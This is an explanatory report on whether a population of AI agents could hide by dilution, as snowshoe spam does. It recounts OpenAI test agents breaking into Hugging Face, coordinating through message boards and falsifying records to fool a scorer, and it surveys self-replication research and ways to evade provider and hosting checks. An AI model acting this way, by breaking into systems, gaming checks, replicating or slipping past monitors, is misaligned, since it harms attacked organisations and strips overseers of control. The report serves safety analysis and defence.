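Hugging Face's security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several of those warnings exposed the intrusion. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Its staff had cut off the attackers' network access by the afternoon of Monday 13 July, so they detected the intrusion about two days after the first break-in on Saturday.

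Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that responders had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the attacker kept trying new paths. Thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, adds that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time.

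Scattered evidence therefore contributed to the delay, but it is less clear that the number of agents did, since one agent making the same thousands of attempts could have left a similar trail. The agents also didn't keep their activity low, as a snowshoe spammer tries to do with each source. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 took place on 11 July alone. The defenders had trouble finding the important part of all this activity.

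Another, more ordinary cause was probably that the break-in began on a weekend. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face recognised the activity as one campaign without knowing how many agents were involved. The 700 agents averaged only about 18 actions each from 11 to 13 July, but they used the same compromised servers and stolen credentials. They also passed commands and results through well-known public websites. A domain reputation check would not have flagged that traffic because the sites had excellent reputations.

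To sort the evidence afterwards, Hugging Face used AI agents to group the actions into about 6,280 clusters and decode the traffic, which it said took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked them. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Defenders who rely on AI to combine thousands of weak signals therefore need a model whose safeguards won't block attack data.

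### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem long before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's report with *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, an account by the programmer Willison (2026) based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet without permission | On 11 June a new model began training with access to the same server |
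| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the server that held the board, which the agents had overloaded | OpenAI shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials, but resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
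| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

The agents had started a new board on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later it told Hugging Face about the credentials it had found so that they could be replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company where the agents had stored files. OpenAI had independently found the same account. Together, the credentials, the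 server name and the account left little doubt about the source of the attack, though any one of them might have had an innocent explanation.

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after staff first saw a message board. The spreading of activity explains little of this delay, because in June the responders had already linked the activity to one test and one board. There was no decision to stop it, and OpenAI says that even after the July failure the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

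Many of the agents would also have stood out individually. OpenAI's coding product can use a second model to review risky actions before an agent takes them, but the company had not used this reviewer in the tests. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and METR did not check them. If the results hold up, OpenAI could have caught many agents by examining them one at a time, without pooling weak evidence.

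The message board made the group even easier to find. The agents had no central controller and had to exchange what they learned, so about 1,200 of them wrote to the same place. Snowshoe addresses don't need to contact one another because the spammer controls them all from his main server. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) that the agents had used for messages.

The agents tried to conceal some of their actions. More than 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained small falsified passages, all easy to notice. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a group of agents could go unnoticed if it tried to hide from the developer's staff.

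### Detection across several companies

An operator can also divide his accounts among AI providers. If he splits them equally among four, each provider can pool only a quarter of them, which halves the linked signal by the square-root rule. The providers would have to share what they know to recover the lost signal.

It has not been established that companies have ever used shared threat data to find one operator's accounts at several AI providers. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that "industry partners" had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, and that this supported some of its attributions. It names neither the partners nor the campaigns, and the partners' information may only have confirmed what Anthropic had already found. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees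 had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output. Anthropic and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct in the same month, but neither accusation shows that they had compared accounts.

The exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July shows how quickly shared data can link two parts of an operation. Hugging Face had been investigating for days and OpenAI only since the day before. Within a day, a comparison of credentials and account names showed that both were investigating the same operation. But the exchange concerned one developer's agents and their victim, not accounts at rival AI providers, and it happened by luck, because OpenAI had asked for help with what it thought was a separate problem.

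Mail receivers have an advantage over AI providers because they all see the same IP address and can look it up on the same blocklist, whereas an account number at one AI provider doesn't identify the same customer at another. To link accounts, AI providers would have to compare payment details, network addresses or the wording of requests, some of which is their customers' private information. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but it has not reported how many accounts the recipients have found using them.

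## Whether dilution would hide a population of AI agents

Snowshoe spam depends on three conditions: the mail can be split into small parts that work independently, each observer judges only what it sees, and nothing visible links the parts. Blocklists weakened the second condition by combining what many observers saw, and investigators defeated the third whenever they found a shared registrant or a run of neighbouring IP addresses.

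An AI population is many running copies of AI agents pursuing common or related goals from separate machines or accounts. Dilution could hide it only to the extent that the conditions that let snowshoe spam escape filters also apply to the agents.

### How small the parts can be

Sending a few hundred messages takes almost no computing power. An AI model normally has to fit into a machine's memory before it can produce anything at a useful speed, so its size limits where it can run:

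memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 1.05 trillion parameters. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB of memory to hold them.

| Parameters | At one byte each | At half a byte each | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
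| 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 14 or 7 |
| 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |

At one byte per parameter, the large model needs two such servers. At half a byte, which makes it somewhat less accurate, it fits on one and leaves 115 GB for the text it is working on. If a processor rented for an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the server would cost $11,520 for 30 days, about 370 times the $31 a month that a seller charged for a snowshoe address in 2009. Many agents can share one copy of the model, but a host would still see a customer with a large, expensive machine.

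Smaller models are much easier to spread across many devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports on tests that Anthropic published in October 2026. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves to new devices, but could not reliably complete the whole process. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

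Anthropic also split a single model, Google's small Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes Anthropic's post, puts the price at about $55 a box and the speed at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, the 15 boxes, which cost about $825 in total, would produce about 33,700 tokens a day, and a job that needed a million tokens would take about a month.

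Boxes that split a model between them also have to exchange intermediate results for every token, whereas snowshoe addresses never need to contact each other. If the boxes were in different homes, internet providers could see steady traffic between different households' TV boxes. The model would probably also run more slowly than it did on Anthropic's boxes, which shared one network.

An agent can be far smaller if it does not carry a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents, such as those built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, that are defined by a small set of text files and rely on a language model running elsewhere. Copying such an agent means copying those files, and almost any server can run it.

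These agents can be split up as easily as spam, but if they use a hosted model, all their requests go to that model's provider. The provider can compare requests across accounts, as Anthropic did with the 24,000 accounts, and can cut off the agents without finding the machines they run on. Anthropic expects later replicators to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. Requests made with a stolen key appear under an honest customer's account, but that customer can notice the extra charges.

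For now, capable agents need either large machines of their own or a provider that sees their requests. That would change if small models became capable enough. Anthropic projected that small models could reach the ability needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed.

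### Whether agents can obtain machines by themselves

A person could rent machines for a population of agents, just as a spammer rents addresses. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper by the AI safety group Palisade Research, distinguishes that threat from the threat of agents that replicate on their own initiative. If agents did that, there would be no customer to disconnect or prosecute.

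*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's 2024 work on autonomous replication for the view that replication differs from other dangerous capabilities because it would let AI systems operate beyond human control. According to the survey, monitoring requests to a hosted model or shutting down servers would no longer stop a system once it could replicate reliably.

The survey judged that this was still some way off in August 2025. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication was thought to require weeks-long tasks. Palisade Research cites a METR estimate that the length of software tasks that models can complete at this success rate doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would reach two 40-hour weeks in the spring of 2027. Programming tasks are only a rough guide, since a replicating agent must also find machines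 and keep its access to them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from a government research body, measures the necessary skills more directly. It divides replication into four capabilities:

- obtaining a model's weights
- getting copies to run on new machines
- obtaining the money or computing power to run them
- keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control

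The institute tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts passes it, with a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93^10). Such a rate could be enough for a population of agents, since its members can try again, but each success would come with about 13 failures that defenders might record.

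Models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency but poor at setting up lasting deployments. All of them failed a simple identity check, for which they needed a fabricated identity card and a matching selfie. The institute expected newer image generators to improve results on that check substantially.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the accompanying caveats. Models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources, and there was not yet evidence that they tried to replicate spontaneously. RepliBench also tests the skills needed for replication one at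 a time, so a model that has them all might still fail to combine them, though one that lacks them probably cannot replicate.

In 2026 researchers began testing the whole process. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in Palisade Research's tests the success rate of the leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so their tests measured how well they could install Qwen instead.

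Palisade Research also built a simulator in which one model produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. The researchers called the result an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) directed by a language model small enough to run on a single processor. The researchers released it from one machine into an isolated virtual network with several kinds of target. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies kept attacking.

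GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to sort its attack data, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle in Anthropic's tests. It reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. But Anthropic had left network ports unlocked, and called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 would not fit on a TV box either. Freedom Bunker notes that GLM-5.2 worked from its own server and put a small Llama model on each machine it reached. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, so turning off its server would presumably have ended the spread.

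Security experts disagreed about how much to infer. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that can improvise might find ways into devices that its creators never considered. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

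According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but a full escape remains hypothetical. The replication tests make an escape more plausible, but they don't show that agents could find enough suitable machines on a defended internet.

### Who would see the activity

Spam is useless unless it reaches strangers, and some of the addresses it reaches are spamtraps. A population of AI agents can run without contacting anyone outside it, so it might avoid the observers who catch spammers. But it needs computing power, and who can notice the population depends on how it gets that power.

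| Source of computing power | Who can notice | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Hosting and payment companies | Identity details, payments, use of the machines |
| Hijacked machines | Owners, internet providers, security companies | Break-in attempts, large transfers, unusual traffic |
| A hosted model | The model's provider | Requests, account details, payments |
| Machines where an organisation placed the agents | That organisation | Bills, logs, more agents than it meant to run |

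Agents that try to hijack devices risk hitting honeypots, decoy machines that security researchers run and that nobody has an honest reason to contact. Honeypots work like pristine spamtraps. If one in 10,000 of the devices that a population tries to hijack is a honeypot, the population will hit, on average, one in its first 10,000 attempts and 100 in its first million, however it divides the attempts among its members.

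How useful those hits are depends on how fast the agents spread. Anthropic expected a replicator on cheap devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 48 days to grow from 15 devices to a million. The population would shrink if owners cleaned or unplugged devices faster than the agents could infect new ones. At the simulator's doubling time of 53 minutes, the same growth would take 14 hours, which is closer to hailstorm spam, where the burst ends before blocklists update.

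Copying a model also creates network traffic that someone could notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compares sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. At one gigabit a second, 100 GB takes about 13 minutes and the large model's 525 GB takes 70 minutes. A 15 GB model takes only two minutes, so copying becomes harder to notice as small models improve. Someone also has to be monitoring the network, which is likelier at a company than in a home with a cheap TV box.

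A population of agents that rents its machines needs an income. Judging by Adconion's forfeiture, spam earned about 49 cents per thousand messages. At that rate, agents renting one large server for $11,520 a month would have to send 23.5 million messages a month, or about 784,000 a day, to cover the rent. They would face the defences that mail receivers have built since 2003. Legitimate work would draw fewer complaints, but someone would have to open an account for customers to pay into.

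Dilution is most likely to work for agents that stay where they are and don't need strangers' machines or money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running and using its resources. If they did nothing else, no spamtrap or honeypot would detect them.

However, the organisation itself can see more than any mail receiver can. It can compare the agents that are running with the ones it meant to run, and it pays for both. But seeing more isn't enough. Weeks before the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, staff saw a message board and let the work continue.

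### Customer checks at data centres

Hosting companies' customer records could link rented machines, as WHOIS once linked domains. In November 2026 the United States extended its rules on who may use advanced processors remotely, but it did so to restrict companies from China and other countries, not to find rogue agents.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarises the rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced processors if it knows that a data centre will use them to give restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Existing services above that level have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)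 calls this a significant policy change, because BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold applies across linked data centres, including sites that share resources or balance work among themselves. This makes dilution harder, because splitting the work among linked sites doesn't lower the count, just as splitting mail among subdomains doesn't lower Google's count.

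The rule also deals with resellers. In 2009 large hosts excused themselves by saying that a spammer was their customer's customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may now need to know about their customers' customers too. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier must assume a prohibited use.

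Even so, the rule would reveal a rogue population only by accident, because it concerns where a company has its headquarters, not whether a person is in charge of the machines. Its threshold of 12 million is also high. An Nvidia H100, a common 80 GB processor, scores about 15,800 on the same measure, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. That is 95 servers with eight processors each, and each server could hold a copy of Mistral Large 4 at half a byte per parameter.

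Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes another measure Congress was considering that autumn, the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee had passed it, and the Senate had put a companion version into its annual defence bill. The tracking would locate a chip without identifying who was using it.

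The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts identity checks in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but opposes broader requirements as a threat to privacy, speech and innovation. It argues that regulators probably could not separate dangerous cyber work from routine work, and that honest companies would avoid security research if it brought extra scrutiny. It proposes trying higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security first.

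The Cato article also mentions the American rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. People can split their transactions to stay below the threshold, though doing so to avoid the report is itself a crime. A customer check required only above a certain amount of computing power would create the same incentive to split.

Identity checks would not have to be perfect to be useful. Persaud allegedly passed them with a false driver's licence, but every model the AI Security Institute tested failed a basic check. For now, the checks probably obstruct an agent acting alone more than they obstruct a human fraudster. An agent with a human helper would be as likely to pass as the human.

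### Whether AI providers have a Spamhaus

Any mail server can check an address with Spamhaus before accepting a message, and Spamhaus does not sell the service it judges. Nobody appears to run an equivalent list that AI and hosting companies check before serving an account or customer.

Companies share what they find. Associated Press (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked the misuse described in its September threat report and passed information to governments and industry partners, hoping other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Such sharing can alert other companies to a method or a known group. A blocklist goes further by letting a receiver check a particular sender when deciding whether to accept its mail.

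Some form of pooling was already clearly needed in 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a largely automated hacking campaign. Analysts from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warn in *AI-enabled Intrusions* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2025) that safeguards for single models will struggle to stop people who divide their activity among thousands of instances. Jason Van der Schyff, one of the analysts, thought the attackers had succeeded by splitting their work into small, harmless-looking requests, which the model could not connect because it had no memory between sessions. The provider's records can cover all of those sessions, but they don't include requests sent to a competitor.

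Existing defences would work against some agents. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. If agents used hijacked TV boxes to send spam, Spamhaus could list the boxes' addresses without knowing that an AI was involved. Such listings would not catch agents that ran on properly rented servers and sent no abusive traffic.

A shared list for AI would also have the problems of the mail lists. If one provider wrongly flagged a customer, that customer might lose access to every provider and would be even less likely than a blocked mail sender to find out why.

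### What would join the parts

Payments are the most direct link between rented machines or paid accounts, and they helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts. Agents on hijacked devices make no such payments, so investigators would need other evidence to link them.

Copies of a model have identical weight files, which an investigator can recognise on any machine he can inspect. But honest people run popular open-weight models too. If 100,000 honest customers and 1,000 members of a population of agents used the same model, less than 1 percent of matches would come from the population. A match can help link machines that are already under suspicion, but it gives little reason to suspect a machine in the first place.

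Copies of one model often respond to the same problem in the same way. OpenAI's agents were working on the same few unsolved tasks before they found one another. This similarity might let a population of agents pursue a common goal without exchanging messages, which would remove the evidence that made OpenAI's agents easiest to find.

A provider could look for accounts that behave alike. Pooled evidence grows with the square root of the number of sources, so a resemblance too faint to notice between two accounts could be detectable across many. But honest customers' agents run on the same models, so they also behave alike, and their activity rises and falls together when a provider releases a new version. Even slightly correlated fluctuations can obscure a combined signal, and the correlation among copies of one model could be strong. A provider would therefore have to compare suspected accounts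 with other users of the same model and software.

Anthropic thinks a realistic worst case might be a swarm of different models that run on different hardware and replicate in several ways. These models would share no weights and would behave less uniformly than copies of one model. But different models may choose differently in the same situation, so they would find it harder to work towards one goal without communicating. They would need common instructions or regular contact, and investigators can look for either.

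A population of agents would be hardest to defend against if its variety increased by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies which evade detection or earn money more efficiently would outlast the others, so the population would adapt. *Personality self-replicators* makes the same argument about agents made of text files. The argument is stronger for these agents because they can easily edit a text file, while a plain copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. But this kind of selection depends on some copies failing. Each copy that defenders catch gives them something to study, and the early ones would probably be the clumsiest.

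### Noticing a population and stopping it

A mail receiver can protect itself from a snowshoe operation by refusing the spammer's mail, even if the spammer's machines keep running. Refusing traffic from AI agents also protects a single target, but stopping the whole population requires shutting down its machines or cutting off its access to the model.

A model provider can shut the agents down on its own if they depend on it. A hosting company can shut down the agents running on machines it rents out. Agents on hijacked devices are harder to stop, because thousands of owners would each have to act. Anthropic calls a replicator of this kind difficult to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

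*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar point about agents that work across organisations in open networks. No party in such a network has authority over all the others, so none can enforce a shutdown once a population of agents has spread. Palisade Research's run spanned four countries, which adds a legal obstacle because investigators might need help from authorities in each one.

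Ordinary botnets already survive this way. Defenders have known about botnets since the early days of the internet and can often identify the infected devices, but many owners never clean them. A population of agents on such devices might last for years after defenders discover it.
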